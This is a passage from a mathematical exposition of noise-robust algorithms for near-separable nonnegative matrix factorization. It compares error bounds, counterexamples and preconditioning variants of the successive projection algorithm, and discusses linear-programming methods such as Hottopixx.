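The noise bound is very conservative because the theorem must hold for every $W$ with the given $K$ and $\sigma_r$, every set of mixtures, and every perturbation of length up to $\varepsilon$, including adversarial ones. For the two components $(0.75, 0.25)$ and $(0.25, 0.75)$, the theorem allows noise of 0.00062, whereas it would take noise of about 0.35 to make the two pure columns coincide.

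SPA can tolerate far more noise than the theorem allows, as simulations by Barbarino and Gillis show. They drew ten components with 40 random entries each, added 100 random mixtures to these ten pure columns, and then added Gaussian noise to every column. The average $\mathcal{K}(W)$ was about 3.7. SPA found exactly the ten pure columns in all 30 matrices as long as the overall size of the noise matrix was at most 13.6 percent of that of the clean data. For this conditioning, the theorem applies only if each noise column is at most about 0.004 percent as long as the longest component, which is thousands of times less.

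In the second test, the components were nearly dependent, with $\mathcal{K}(W)$ around 550,000. SPA recovered everything only up to a relative noise of 0.000005. The theorem would allow about $10^{-20}$, far below double-precision rounding error. Between the two tests, $\mathcal{K}(W)$ rose by a factor of about 150,000 and the tolerated noise fell by a factor of about 27,000, which is much less than the cubic decline in the theorem.

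In a third, harder test, Barbarino and Gillis used the midpoints between all pairs of ten well-conditioned components as the mixed columns, and pushed each midpoint away from the average of the components. SPA still made no mistakes until the push exceeded 18 percent of the midpoint's distance from that average.

Nobody can check the theorem's condition directly on real data, because $K(W)$ and $\sigma_r(W)$ depend on the unknown components. In practice, the theorem is more useful for identifying what makes the problem hard than for the numerical bound it gives, so it is important to know whether the dependence on $\mathcal{K}(W)^2$ is real or an artefact of the proof.

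### The first column is more reliable

The older theorem overstates the worst-case error in the first column that SPA selects. Barbarino and Gillis proved that if $\varepsilon \le \sigma_r(W)/(8\mathcal{K}(W))$, this column lies within $33\,\mathcal{K}(W)\,\varepsilon$ of a component. With $K = 1$ and $\sigma_r = 0.1$, the error is at most 330 times the noise, compared with 8,001 times in the older theorem. The new result also allows noise up to 0.00125, but at that level the error bound is 0.41, which gives little information about components that may be only 0.14 apart.

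The older proof loses a factor of $\mathcal{K}(W)$ when it converts weights into distances. It assumes that the contaminating component may be very close when it estimates how much length the mixture loses, and very far away when it estimates the resulting error. Both cannot be true at once. Suppose the column contains a small share $\delta$ of a component at distance $d$. Mixing costs about $\delta d^2$ in squared length, and noise can hide only an amount of order $\varepsilon K$. The share $\delta$ is therefore at most of order $\varepsilon K/d^2$, and the column moves by

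$$\delta d \;\lesssim\; \frac{\varepsilon K}{d} \;\lesssim\; \frac{\varepsilon K}{\sigma_r} \;=\; \varepsilon\,\mathcal{K}(W).$$

A distant contaminant does more harm per unit of weight, but it also shortens the column more, so SPA tolerates less of it.

The improvement extends to both columns when $r = 2$. After the first round, only one component of any substantial length remains. Mixing it with the short remnant of the first one reduces its length in direct proportion to the remnant's share, so noise can hide only a share of order $\varepsilon/\sigma_2$. That share corresponds to an error of order $\varepsilon\,\mathcal{K}(W)$ in the original data. By the constants of Barbarino and Gillis, both columns have an error of at most $18\,\mathcal{K}(W)\,\varepsilon$ if $\varepsilon \le \sigma_2(W)/(271\,\mathcal{K}(W))$. For the components $(a, 1-a)$ and $(1-a, a)$, the two theorems compare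 as follows:

| $a$ | Noise limit, Gillis and Vavasis | Error bound | Noise limit, Barbarino and Gillis | Error bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.00062 | $201\,\varepsilon$ | 0.0012 | $28\,\varepsilon$ |
| 0.51 | 0.00000005 | $100{,}041\,\varepsilon$ | 0.0000021 | $636\,\varepsilon$ |

### Why the second step can fail with three components

With three or more components, the square is real. Whether it could be removed had been an open question, listed in a 2020 book by Gillis, until Barbarino and Gillis constructed a family of matrices on which SPA makes an error of order $\varepsilon\,\mathcal{K}(W)^2$ in its second step. Scaled so that the longest has length one, the three components are

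$$w_1 = (1,\,0,\,0), \quad w_2 = \left(0,\,\tfrac12,\,-\delta\right), \quad w_3 = \left(\tfrac12,\,\tfrac12,\,\delta\right), \quad \text{with } 0 < \delta < \tfrac14.$$

Here $\delta$ is a parameter of the components, no longer a weight. SPA first selects $w_1$, which is by far the longest, and then projects, which sets the first coordinate of every column to zero. Before the projection, $w_2$ and $w_3$ are about 0.5 apart, mainly because their first coordinates differ. Afterwards, they are only $2\delta$ apart and have the same length.

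A mixture of $w_2$ and $w_3$ is now almost as long as either of them. If $w_3$ has a share $t$, the mixture's squared length in the residual is only $4t(1-t)\delta^2$ below theirs, and a little noise can make up the difference. But in the original data, the mixture is still about $t/2$ away from $w_2$. The argument for the first column fails here because SPA compares lengths in the residual, where $w_3$ is close to $w_2$, while we measure the error in the original space, where they are far apart.

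Set $\delta = 0.1$ and mix 82 percent of $w_2$ with 18 percent of $w_3$. Let noise of length 0.003 shorten the residuals of both pure columns and lengthen that of the mixture:

| | $w_2$ | $w_3$ | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean column | (0, 0.5, −0.1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.1) | (0.09, 0.5, −0.064) |
| Length after projecting out $w_1$ | 0.5099 | 0.5099 | 0.5041 |
| The same with noise | 0.5069 | 0.5069 | 0.5071 |

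SPA selects the mixture second and $w_3$ third, so it never returns the pure column for $w_2$. The closest column it does return is 0.097 away from $w_2$, about 32 times the noise. (In the original construction, the share of $w_3$ is slightly larger, and the three residuals tie exactly.)

Reducing $\delta$ to 0.01 raises $\mathcal{K}(W)$ from 7.5 to 75. Successive projection then selects the same 82/18 mixture with noise of only 0.00003, and the error is still about 0.09, or 3,000 times the noise. A tenfold rise in $\mathcal{K}(W)$ therefore makes the error per unit of noise about a hundred times larger. In both cases, the error is a little over half of $\mathcal{K}(W)^2\varepsilon$, so the constant 80 in the theorem may be far too large, but no proof can replace the square with a lower power. This construction does not show whether the theorem's limit on the noise is the best possible.

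The first column that plain SPA selects therefore has a better guarantee than the later ones. Transforming the data before selection can reduce the dependence on $\mathcal{K}(W)$ to a single factor.

### Can the bound ignore the smallest singular value?

Jin, Moryoussef and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Algorithm and Bounds for Successive Projection*, a paper at the ICLR machine learning conference, proposed a different improvement for weights that sum to exactly one. They replace $\sigma_r(W)$ by the next larger singular value, $\sigma_{r-1}(W)$. If the noise is small enough, their theorem claims an error of at most

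$$\left(1 + \frac{30\,K(W)}{\sigma_{r-1}(W)}\,\max\!\left\{1, \frac{K(W)}{\sigma_{r-1}(W)}\right\}\right)\beta,$$

where $\beta$ is a more lenient measure of noise than $\varepsilon$.

The components are the corners of a simplex, such as a triangle when $r = 3$. Jin and colleagues start from the argument that moving the whole simplex, which does not change its shape, should not change how hard it is to find the corners. But $\sigma_r(W)$ is at most $\sqrt r$ times the distance from the origin to the simplex's centre, so it approaches zero as the centre moves towards the origin, however large the simplex is. The size of the simplex does, however, put a lower limit on $\sigma_{r-1}(W)$.

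In their example, the corners are $(20,20,10)$, $(20,30,10)$ and $(30,22,10)$, and the error bound falls from about 2,150 to about 19. Most of the improvement comes from the factor multiplying the noise, which drops from about 43,000 to about 660. (Recomputing from the stated corners gives about 36,000 and 550, with the same ratio.) Even a bound of about 19 is of little use, since two of the corners are only 10 apart. The noise in the example also exceeds the limits that both proofs require.

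Barbarino and Gillis showed with a small counterexample that the replacement is impossible. Let the components be $w_1 = (0,1)$ and $w_2 = (0,0)$, and let the data be

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \varepsilon & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first column is $w_1$, the second is a noisy copy of $w_1$, and the third is $w_2$. SPA selects the noisy copy first because it is slightly longer than $w_1$. After the projection, the first column has length about $\varepsilon$, while $w_2$ has length zero. SPA therefore selects $w_1$ again and misses $w_2$ by a distance of 1, however small $\varepsilon$ is. Since $K(W) = \sigma_1(W) = 1$, the formula of Jin and colleagues would give an error bound of $31\,\varepsilon$.

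SPA makes the same mistake when $w_2 = (\eta, 0)$ with $0 < \eta < \varepsilon$, even though the components are then linearly independent. The mistake depends on whether the part of the last component outside the span of the others is longer than the noise. That length is at least $\sigma_r(W)$, but $\sigma_{r-1}(W)$ gives no such lower bound.

The proof by Jin and colleagues has a gap at this very point. Its induction covers only the first $r-1$ rounds, and the counterexample fails in round $r$. One of its lemmas is also wrong. It claims that for any two weight vectors $h$ and $h'$ that each sum to one,

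$$\|W(h - h')\|_2 \;\ge\; \sigma_{r-1}(W)\,\|h - h'\|_2.$$

In the counterexample, the weight vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ make the left side 1 and the right side $\sqrt2$. The inequality holds if we subtract the average component from every column of $W$ and use the singular value of the resulting matrix.

Moving the simplex does not change the underlying problem, as Jin and colleagues say, but it does change what SPA selects, because SPA measures every length from the origin. This affects their own method, which reduces the data to $r-1$ dimensions before running SPA. In that space, $r$ components are always linearly dependent, and the residual is zero after at most $r-1$ rounds, with or without noise. Their preprint has not been revised since the original version of 16 March 2024, and no public correction or reply to the counterexample has been found.

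The objection does not apply to their more lenient measure of noise, $\beta$. It is the larger of two distances: the farthest that any data column lies outside the simplex, and the farthest that any component lies from its best pure column. Noise that moves a mixed column within the simplex therefore does not increase $\beta$, which is reasonable because the moved column is still an exact mixture, with different weights. We can relabel columns the same way in the theorem of Gillis and Vavasis, keeping the best pure column for each component and treating every other column as a noisy version of the nearest point in the simplex. Every noise column then has length at most $\beta$, so the theorem holds with $\beta$ in place of $\varepsilon$ and $\sigma_r(W)$ unchanged.

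## Can transforming the data first make the selection more reliable?

Suppose the components are $w_1 = (11, 10)$ and $w_2 = (10, 11)$, and the data contain both of them and their midpoint. The pure columns have length 14.87 and the midpoint has length 14.85. If noise shortens both pure columns by 0.06 percent and lengthens the midpoint by as much, SPA picks the midpoint first. Multiplying every column by $W^{-1}$ before running SPA turns the pure columns into $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ and the midpoint into $(0.5, 0.5)$, which has length 0.71. Noise of the same kind would then have to change the lengths by 17 percent to cause a mistake. Gillis and Ma (2014), in *Enhancing Pure-Pixel Identification Performance via Preconditioning*, use a family of matrices like $W$ to show how much transforming the data this way, called preconditioning, can improve the selection.

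Like the projections in SPA, multiplying by a matrix $Q$ from the left does not change the weights:

$$QX = (QW)H + QN.$$

SPA now faces the components $QW$ instead of $W$. The ideal $Q$ is the inverse of $W$, or its left inverse if $W$ has more rows than columns. It turns the components into the identity matrix, for which $\mathcal{K} = 1$. It also transforms the noise, and can stretch a noise column by a factor of up to $1/\sigma_r(W)$. The theorem for plain SPA, applied to the transformed data, therefore requires

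$$\varepsilon \;<\; \frac{\sigma_r(W)}{81}\,\min\!\left(\frac{1}{2\sqrt{r-1}},\,\frac14\right).$$

Its proof also shows that other components make up a share of at most $40\,\varepsilon/\sigma_r(W)$ of a selected column. In the original data, that column lies within $\varepsilon\,(1 + 80\,\mathcal{K}(W))$ of a component. For plain SPA, the noise limit and the error bound both depend on the square of $\mathcal{K}(W)$. With $K(W) = 1$, $\sigma_r(W) = 0.1$ and $r = 5$, the ideal preconditioner raises the noise limit from 0.0000031 to 0.00031 and lowers the error bound per unit of noise from 8,001 to 801.

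Since $W$ is unknown, one has to estimate its inverse from the data.

### An ellipsoid around the data

Gillis and Vavasis (2013), in *Semidefinite Programming Based Preconditioning for More Robust Near-Separable Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, obtain the estimate from the smallest ellipsoid that is centred at the origin and contains every data column. They first reduce the data to $r$ dimensions with a truncated singular value decomposition (SVD), which gives the closest approximation of rank $r$, so that $W$ becomes square. A positive definite matrix $A$ describes the ellipsoid of all points with $x^\top A x \le 1$, and its volume shrinks as the determinant of $A$ grows. The problem is therefore

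$$\max_A\; \det(A) \quad \text{such that} \quad x_j^\top A\, x_j \le 1 \;\text{ for all } j.$$

One can write this as a semidefinite program, a convex problem in which the unknown is a matrix without negative eigenvalues.

Without noise, the solution is $A = (WW^\top)^{-1}$. It satisfies the constraints because a data column $x = Wh$ gives $x^\top A x = \|h\|_2^2$, which is at most one when the weights sum to at most one. No other matrix that satisfies the constraints has a larger determinant. If $A$ is any such matrix and $C = W^\top A W$, then the diagonal entries of $C$ are $w_k^\top A w_k$, which are at most one because the components are data columns. The eigenvalues of $C$ therefore sum to at most $r$, so their product, $\det(C)$, is at most one. Hence $\det(A) = \det(C)/\det(W)^2$ is at most $1/\det(W)^2$, which is the determinant of $(WW^\top)^{-1}$.

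Factoring $A$ as $Q^\top Q$ then gives $Q = W^{-1}$ up to a rotation or reflection, which does not affect lengths. For the components $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 0.1)$, the ellipse is ten times as wide as it is high, and $Q$ stretches the second coordinate tenfold.

With noise $\varepsilon \le \sigma_r(W)/(8r\sqrt r)$, the eigenvalues of $C$ sum to at most $r+1$ and their product stays close to one, so they cannot be very unequal. Gillis and Ma bound the ratio of the largest to the smallest by 12, so the condition number of $QW$ is at most $\sqrt{12} \approx 3.5$, however close the original components are to being linearly dependent. SPA on the transformed data tolerates noise of order $\sigma_r(W)/(r\sqrt r)$, a factor of $r$ below the ideal case, and its error is of order $\varepsilon\,\mathcal{K}(W)$.

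The drawback is the running time, since a standard interior-point method needs on the order of $r^6 + n^3$ operations per iteration, which is impractical for a million pixels. But at most $r(r+1)/2$ columns determine the ellipsoid, so Gillis and Vavasis start with a small set of columns chosen by SPA, solve the problem for those, and add the columns that violate the constraints most. The solution also need not be very accurate. Gillis and Ma proved that an $A$ with half the optimal determinant increases the error bound by a factor of less than three.

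*Ellipsoidal Rounding for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization Under Noisy Separability* (Mizutani, 2013) uses the same ellipsoid to discard columns, keeping only those on its surface as candidates. The method's guarantee requires that no pure column has a near copy in the data, which Gillis and Vavasis consider unreasonable in practice. An image of a lake, for instance, contains many nearly identical pixels of water.

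### Cheaper estimates

SPA itself provides a rough estimate of $W$, so Gillis and Ma run it once, multiply the data by $Q$, the left inverse of the $r$ selected columns, and run it again on the result. This method, SPA², takes about twice as long as SPA. If the noise is within the limit for plain SPA, the first run finds every component to within a fraction of $\sigma_r(W)$. That is accurate enough to reduce the condition number of $QW$ to at most about 3.5, and the second run then has an error of order $\varepsilon\,\mathcal{K}(W)$. The proven noise limit is no higher than for plain SPA because the first run must still succeed. A third run would not improve the order of the bound, and Gillis and Ma saw no significant benefit from one in practice.

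Another method, from *A Practical Algorithm for Topic Modeling with Provable Guarantees* (2012), corrects the initial selection one column at a time. For each selected column, it projects the data onto the orthogonal complement of the other $r-1$ selected columns and replaces the selected column with the one whose projection is longest, so early choices can be revised using later ones. The complete procedure, called Fast Anchor Words (FAW), also has an error of order $\varepsilon\,\mathcal{K}(W)$, but takes about $r$ times as long as SPA.

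Whitening uses all columns instead of a selection. If $U_r \Sigma_r V_r^\top$ is the truncated SVD of the data, the preconditioner is $Q = \Sigma_r^{-1} U_r^\top$ and the transformed data are $V_r^\top$, whose rows are orthonormal. Without noise, the transformed data equal $(QW)H$, so $QW$ has the same condition number as $H$, which depends on the distribution of the weights and not on the components. If all columns other than the first $r$ pure ones are copies of a single component, the condition number is $\sqrt{n-r+1}$, about 1,000 for an image with a million pixels, so whitening can make the problem harder than it was.

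It does much better when the data spread evenly over the simplex. Gillis and Ma analyse weights drawn from a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, a standard model for random proportions. When its parameter $\beta$ is 1, all combinations of proportions are equally likely, and smaller values move the data towards the corners. With many columns and little noise, the condition number of $QW$ is at most about $\sqrt{1 + r\beta}$. For ten components, this is 2.4 at $\beta = 0.5$ and 10 at $\beta = 10$, where most columns are heavily mixed. A component that is rare throughout the data also makes the bound worse.

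The guarantees compare as follows, without constants and with $\mathcal{K}$ short for $\mathcal{K}(W)$. (For replacement and whitening, the published bounds use the ordinary condition number, which is up to $\sqrt r$ times larger.)

| Method | Admissible noise | Error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPA | $\sigma_r/(\sqrt r\,\mathcal{K}^2)$ | $\varepsilon\,\mathcal{K}^2$ | about $2mnr$ operations |
| Ellipsoid, then SPA | $\sigma_r/(r\sqrt r)$ | $\varepsilon\,\mathcal{K}$ | SVD and semidefinite program |
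| SPA² | $\sigma_r/(\sqrt r\,\mathcal{K}^2)$ | $\varepsilon\,\mathcal{K}$ | about twice SPA |
| SPA with replacement | $\sigma_r/(r\,\mathcal{K}^2)$ | $\varepsilon\,\mathcal{K}$ | about $r$ times SPA |
| Whitening, then SPA (worst case) | $\sigma_r/(\sqrt r\,(n-r+1)^{3/2})$ | $(n-r+1)^{3/2}\,\varepsilon\,\mathcal{K}$ | SVD and SPA |

The noise limit for the ellipsoid also holds for minimum-volume factorization, which does not select data columns. Barbarino, Gillis and Saha (2025), in *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition*, look for components that span the smallest volume while reproducing every data column to within $\varepsilon$. They prove recovery when pure columns exist and the noise is of order $\sigma_r(W)/(r\sqrt r)$, but their error bound has an additional factor of $r\sqrt r$.

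### The factor that remains

Barbarino and Gillis proved that neither SPA² nor the ellipsoid method can have an error bound of lower order than $\varepsilon\,\mathcal{K}(W)$. Their construction for SPA² needs only two components. Let these be $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 0.1)$, so that $\mathcal{K}(W) = 10$, and let the noise level be 0.01. The data contain one mixture, with a share of 20.2 percent of the long component. Noise shortens the short pure column and raises the second coordinate of the mixture:

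| | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean column | (1, 0) | (0, 0.1) | (0.2017, 0.0798) |
| Noisy column | (1, 0) | (0, 0.09) | (0.2017, 0.0898) |
| Length after projecting out $w_1$ | 0 | 0.0900 | 0.0898 |
| Noisy column after preconditioning | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.2017, 0.9981) |
| Length after preconditioning | 1 | 1 | 1.018 |

The first run of SPA correctly picks $w_1$ and then the noisy copy of $w_2$, the second by a margin of 0.0002. Multiplying by the inverse of these two columns stretches the second coordinate by a factor of 11, which makes the mixture the longest column, so the second run picks the mixture first and $w_1$ second. The closest selected column to $w_2$ is then 0.202 away, twenty times the noise, compared with an error of 0.01 for plain SPA. If the short component has length 0.01 and the noise is 0.001, the share and the error stay about the same, so the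 error is two hundred times the noise.

A slight change to the example can make the ellipsoid method fail. If the mixture appears in the data as $(0.2, 0.09)$, it lies outside the smallest ellipse around the two pure columns. The ellipse must grow until the mixture is on its surface. Every column on the surface has length one after preconditioning, so SPA may select the mixture first, which is about 0.2 away from $w_2$.

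### Moving the origin

SPA measures lengths from the origin, so moving the origin to a better place can make its selection more reliable. If the weights sum to exactly one, subtracting the same vector from every column moves the origin without changing the weights.

Translated SPA (T-SPA), which comes from the same topic-modelling paper as the replacement step, selects the longest column as usual. It then subtracts this column from all the others instead of projecting it out. From the second selection onwards, it proceeds like SPA. Barbarino and Gillis point out that the translation can greatly improve the conditioning. In their example, the components are the columns of

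$$W = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 & 0 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 \\ \delta & \delta & \delta \end{pmatrix},$$

with a small $\delta$. They form a sizeable triangle that almost contains the origin. The smallest singular value is $\sqrt3\,\delta$, so $\mathcal{K}(W)$ is of order $1/\delta$, or about 82 at $\delta = 0.01$. T-SPA selects the first column and subtracts it from the other two, which become $(2, 1, 0)$ and $(1, 2, 0)$. Their singular values are 3 and 1 and their length is $\sqrt5$, so $\mathcal{K}$ falls to $\sqrt5 \approx 2.24$, whatever the value of $\delta$. At worst, a translation by one of the components doubles $\mathcal{K}(W)$.

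T-SPA also keeps an error bound of order $\varepsilon\,\mathcal{K}(W)$ for one step longer than SPA. Barbarino and Gillis proved this bound for its first two columns, and for all three when $r = 3$. The three components on which SPA's second step makes an error of order $\varepsilon\,\mathcal{K}(W)^2$ illustrate the difference. In the version with $\delta = 0.1$, projecting out $w_1$ left $w_2$ and the 82/18 mixture with nearly equal lengths, 0.510 and 0.504. Subtracting $w_1$ instead leaves them with lengths of 1.12 and 1.04, and noise of 0.003 is too small to close that gap.

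Barbarino and Gillis introduced translated lifted SPA (TL-SPA), which subtracts the average data column from every column and then appends a row whose entries all equal a constant $c$. This row lifts the simplex away from the origin. If the average data column equals the average component, the lifted components have the $r-1$ nonzero singular values of the centred components and one more, $c\sqrt r$. The best $c$ puts this extra value between the largest and smallest of the others. In the example above, $c = 0.58$ gives $\mathcal{K} \approx 1.5$.

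In practice, TL-SPA has to estimate a good $c$ from the data, but the exact value seems to matter little. In one set of tests, halving or doubling $c$ raised the average conditioning only from 2.6 to 3.0, though multiplying $c$ by ten raised it to 10.6. TL-SPA has no proven guarantee, since the average data column can be far from the average component.

All these translations require weights that sum to one, so images with shadows need normalising first, at the usual price in noise.

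### How much the variants gain in tests

Barbarino and Gillis also tested five variants in the three simulations described earlier for plain SPA: T-SPA, FAW (which starts from T-SPA), TL-SPA, SPA², and TL-SPA², which runs SPA² on the translated and lifted data. They left out the ellipsoid method because it had performed much like SPA² in earlier tests. The random mixtures had Dirichlet weights with $\beta = 0.5$. A fourth test used midpoints in nine dimensions. The table gives the highest noise level at which each algorithm found every pure column in all 30 matrices, on the same relative scales as before.

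| Algorithm | Random mixtures, well-conditioned | Random mixtures, ill-conditioned | Midpoints, well-conditioned | Midpoints, nine dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPA | 0.136 | 0.0000050 | 0.182 | 0 |
| T-SPA | 0.136 | 0.0000193 | 0.174 | 0.017 |
| FAW | 0.136 | 0.0000193 | 0.263 | 0.100 |
| TL-SPA | 0.136 | 0.0000193 | 0.166 | 0.017 |
| SPA² | 0.136 | 0.0000193 | 0.380 | 0 |
| TL-SPA² | 0.136 | 0.0000193 | 0.417 | 0.302 |

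With well-conditioned components and random noise, none of the variants improves on plain SPA. With ill-conditioned components, all of them tolerate about four times as much noise, which is still very little. Translation cannot help much there because the second-smallest singular value is nearly as small as the smallest. The clear differences appear with midpoints, where SPA² tolerates twice the push that SPA does. (In the last column, ten components lie in nine dimensions, so neither SPA nor SPA² can find all of them.)

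A preconditioner built from wrongly selected columns can do harm. In the first test, SPA² reduced the average $\mathcal{K}$ from 3.7 to 1.2 at a noise level of 0.10, but raised it from 3.7 to about 24 at 0.46. Barbarino and Gillis do not consider this a concern because all six algorithms perform much worse at such noise levels.

Gillis and Ma had earlier included the ellipsoid method and whitening in a midpoint test with 20 components. SPA found every pure column up to a push of 0.08, SPA² up to 0.39, and the ellipsoid method and whitening up to 0.45. The ellipsoid method took 3,508 seconds for the whole test, compared with 34 for whitening, 31 for SPA² and 4 for SPA. Whitening did well because the midpoints spread evenly over the simplex. The condition number of $H$ was only 1.38, while that of $W$ averaged about 22.5.

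Gillis and Ma also used a simulated image of the Hubble telescope with eight materials and 16,384 pixels. SPA missed two of the materials, while all three preconditioned versions found all eight. SPA² took 0.37 seconds, whitening 2.18 and the ellipsoid method 4.74. But in preliminary tests on real hyperspectral images, none of the preconditioners gave a significant advantage. They suspect that the noise in such images exceeds the limits in the theorems and that outliers distort the selection.

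## What do linear programs gain over greedy selection?

SPA selects one column at a time, so a bad early choice affects every later projection. Linear programs can compare each column with all the others at once, as in the exact test from the first section, which keeps a column if the other columns cannot reproduce it. But that test is unreliable under noise, because a small perturbation can move a mixture outside the hull of the other columns, and a near-copy of a pure column can make that column look like a mixture. The linear-programming methods in this section address these problems in different ways. Unless stated otherwise, their analyses assume that the columns of the clean data and of $W$ sum to one, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest 1-norm of any noise column.

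### One program per column

Arora and colleagues gave the first robust version. It depends on a number $\alpha$, the smallest 1-norm distance from any component to the convex hull of the other components. If $\varepsilon$ is at least $\alpha/2$, noise can move a component into that hull, and no method can then tell that it was a separate component. For each data column, the algorithm does the following:

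1. Set aside all columns within a distance of $5\varepsilon/\alpha + 2\varepsilon$.
2. Solve a linear program to find the distance from the column to the convex hull of the columns that remain.
3. Keep the column if this distance exceeds $2\varepsilon$.

The first step removes near-copies, which could otherwise reproduce a pure column. If a mixed column is far from every pure one, the pure columns it combines all remain after this step. Noise in these columns and in the mixed column can separate it from their hull by at most $2\varepsilon$, so the algorithm drops it. A mixed column close to a pure one may survive, but it is a good substitute for that pure column. Every survivor lies within $5\varepsilon/\alpha + 3\varepsilon$ of a component, so two survivors for the same component are at most twice that far apart. The algorithm groups survivors by this distance and returns one from each group.

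If $\varepsilon < \alpha^2/(20 + 13\alpha)$, the method works with error at most $10\varepsilon/\alpha + 6\varepsilon$. But it must solve $n$ linear programs and compute the distances between all pairs of columns. It also needs $\alpha$ as an input, and $\alpha$ depends on the unknown components. Gillis (2012), in *Robustness Analysis of Hottopixx, a Linear Programming Model for Factoring Nonnegative Matrices*, knew of no efficient way to compute $\alpha$.

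### One program for all columns

Bittorf, Recht and colleagues (2012), in *Factoring nonnegative matrices with linear programs*, replaced the $n$ programs with a single one, called Hottopixx. It rests on the fact that a separable matrix can serve as its own dictionary. If the pure columns come first, then $X = W[I_r, H']$ without noise, and

$$X = X C_0, \qquad C_0 = \begin{pmatrix} I_r & H' \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

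The matrix $C_0$ has size $n \times n$, and only $r$ of its rows contain nonzero entries. Column $j$ of $C_0$ gives the recipe for data column $j$, and row $i$ gives the amounts of data column $i$ in all the recipes. A model of the form $X \approx XC$ with few rows in use is called a self-dictionary model. Hottopixx looks for such a $C$ by solving

$$\min_{C \ge 0}\; \sum_i p_i C_{ii} \quad \text{such that} \quad \begin{cases} \big\|x_j - \sum_i C_{ij}x_i\big\|_1 \le 2\varepsilon & \text{for all } j,\\ \sum_i C_{ii} = r, & \\ C_{ii} \le 1,\;\; C_{ij} \le C_{ii} & \text{for all } i, j, \end{cases}$$

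and selects the $r$ columns with the largest diagonal entries. (Bittorf and colleagues select rows, so their version is the transpose of this one.)

The entry $C_{ii}$ is the weight of column $i$ in its own reconstruction. A pure column must have a weight close to one because the other columns cannot reproduce it, while a mixture can have a weight of zero. The diagonal of $C_0$ therefore has $r$ ones and $n-r$ zeros, which is why the program fixes the trace at $r$. The limit of $2\varepsilon$ keeps $C_0$ feasible under noise, since $X - XC_0 = N - NC_0$.

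The condition $C_{ij} \le C_{ii}$ limits column $i$'s weight in reconstructing any other column to its own diagonal entry. Without it, two copies of a pure column could reproduce each other with zeros on the diagonal, and the program could assign the trace to mixtures instead. The objective coefficients $p_i$ can be any distinct numbers, chosen so that the program selects one exact copy over another.

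Consider the columns $x_1 = (1, 0)$, $x_2 = (0, 1)$ and their midpoint $x_3 = (0.5, 0.5)$, with $r = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0$. Any use of $x_2$ or $x_3$ in the recipe for $x_1$ would add to its second coordinate, which is zero. Hence $C_{11} = 1$, and by symmetry $C_{22} = 1$. These two entries use up the trace, so $C_{33} = 0$. The cap then rules out $x_3$ in every recipe, and the only solution is

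$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 1 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the user sets $\varepsilon = 0.2$ although the data are clean, each recipe may have an error of 0.4, so $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ can fall to 0.6. The trace must still be 2, and if $x_3$ has the lowest cost, the program gives it the remaining 0.8. Hottopixx then selects the mixture and only one of the pure columns. This happens in the example whenever $\varepsilon$ exceeds $1/6$. *Robust Near-Separable Nonnegative Matrix Factorization Using Linear Optimization* (Gillis and Luce, 2013) shows that with $r$ unit vectors and their average the threshold is $1/(2(r+1))$, because the weight removed from every pure column can go to the same mixture.

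### Why the diagonal identifies the pure columns

Gillis's analysis also uses $\kappa$, the smallest 1-norm distance from a component to the conical hull of the others, and $\beta$, the largest weight of any component in a mixed column. The distance $\kappa$ satisfies $\kappa \le \alpha \le 2\kappa$ and, unlike $\mathcal{K}(W)$, is large when the components are easy to tell apart. If $\beta$ is below one, no mixed column comes arbitrarily close to a pure one.

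The argument is simplest if the columns of $C$ also sum to one, which one could add as a constraint. Let $x_j$ be the pure column for component $k$. The recipe reproduces $x_j$ to within $2\varepsilon$, and noise in $x_j$ and in its ingredients adds at most another $2\varepsilon$, so the same recipe reproduces $w_k$ from the clean data to within $4\varepsilon$. The column $x_j$ itself contributes $C_{jj}$ units of component $k$. The other columns together contribute at most $\beta(1 - C_{jj})$. At least $(1-\beta)(1-C_{jj})$ is therefore missing, and replacing it with other components costs at least $\kappa$ per unit. Hence

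$$\kappa(1-\beta)(1-C_{jj}) \le 4\varepsilon, \qquad\text{or}\qquad C_{jj} \ge 1 - \frac{4\varepsilon}{\kappa(1-\beta)}.$$

If every such entry exceeds $r/(r+1)$, the $r$ pure columns use more than $r^2/(r+1)$ of the trace. All the mixed columns together then have less than $r/(r+1)$, so the $r$ largest entries belong to the pure columns. Without the extra constraint on $C$, Gillis obtains the condition

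$$\varepsilon \le \frac{\kappa(1-\beta)}{9(r+1)}.$$

The selected columns are then exactly the noisy pure ones, with an error of at most $\varepsilon$. The original theorem of Bittorf and colleagues had a similar bound but also included a limit proportional to $\alpha^2$. Gillis also proved that for $r \ge 3$ Hottopixx can fail once $\varepsilon$ reaches $\kappa(1-\beta)/((r-1)(1-\beta)+1)$, so some dependence on $r$ is unavoidable for this program.

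### When pure columns have copies

The condition on the noise becomes useless when $\beta = 1$, meaning a component has more than one pure column. Bittorf and colleagues state that their theorem allows exact copies, but in their proof they treat all the weight near a pure column as if it belonged to that column alone. Gillis calls the requirement of isolated pure columns "very unnatural". If the columns are words, this requirement would mean each topic has exactly one anchor word.

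When a column has near-copies, the program may spread weight across them instead of putting it all on one. Suppose $r = 2$, the first component has five near-copies with diagonal entries of 0.19 each, and the second has two, with entries of 0.60 and 0.35. A mixture has the remaining 0.10. Hottopixx selects the two largest entries, which both belong to the second component, so it misses the first. Gillis constructed matrices in which such spreading makes Hottopixx miss a component by a distance of $\kappa + \varepsilon$, for noise levels above $\kappa/(r-1)^2$.

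His remedy adds up the diagonal entries of neighbouring columns. In the example, each of the two clusters has a total of 0.95. The procedure works as follows:

1. Start with a radius of $2\varepsilon$.
2. For each column, add up the diagonal entries of all columns within that radius.
3. Select the column with the largest total if it exceeds $r/(r+1)$, then remove the entries it has used from the other totals. Repeat until no total is large enough.
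4. If there are fewer than $r$ selected columns, double the radius and start the selection again.

Let $\omega$ be the smallest 1-norm distance between two components. The procedure is guaranteed to work if

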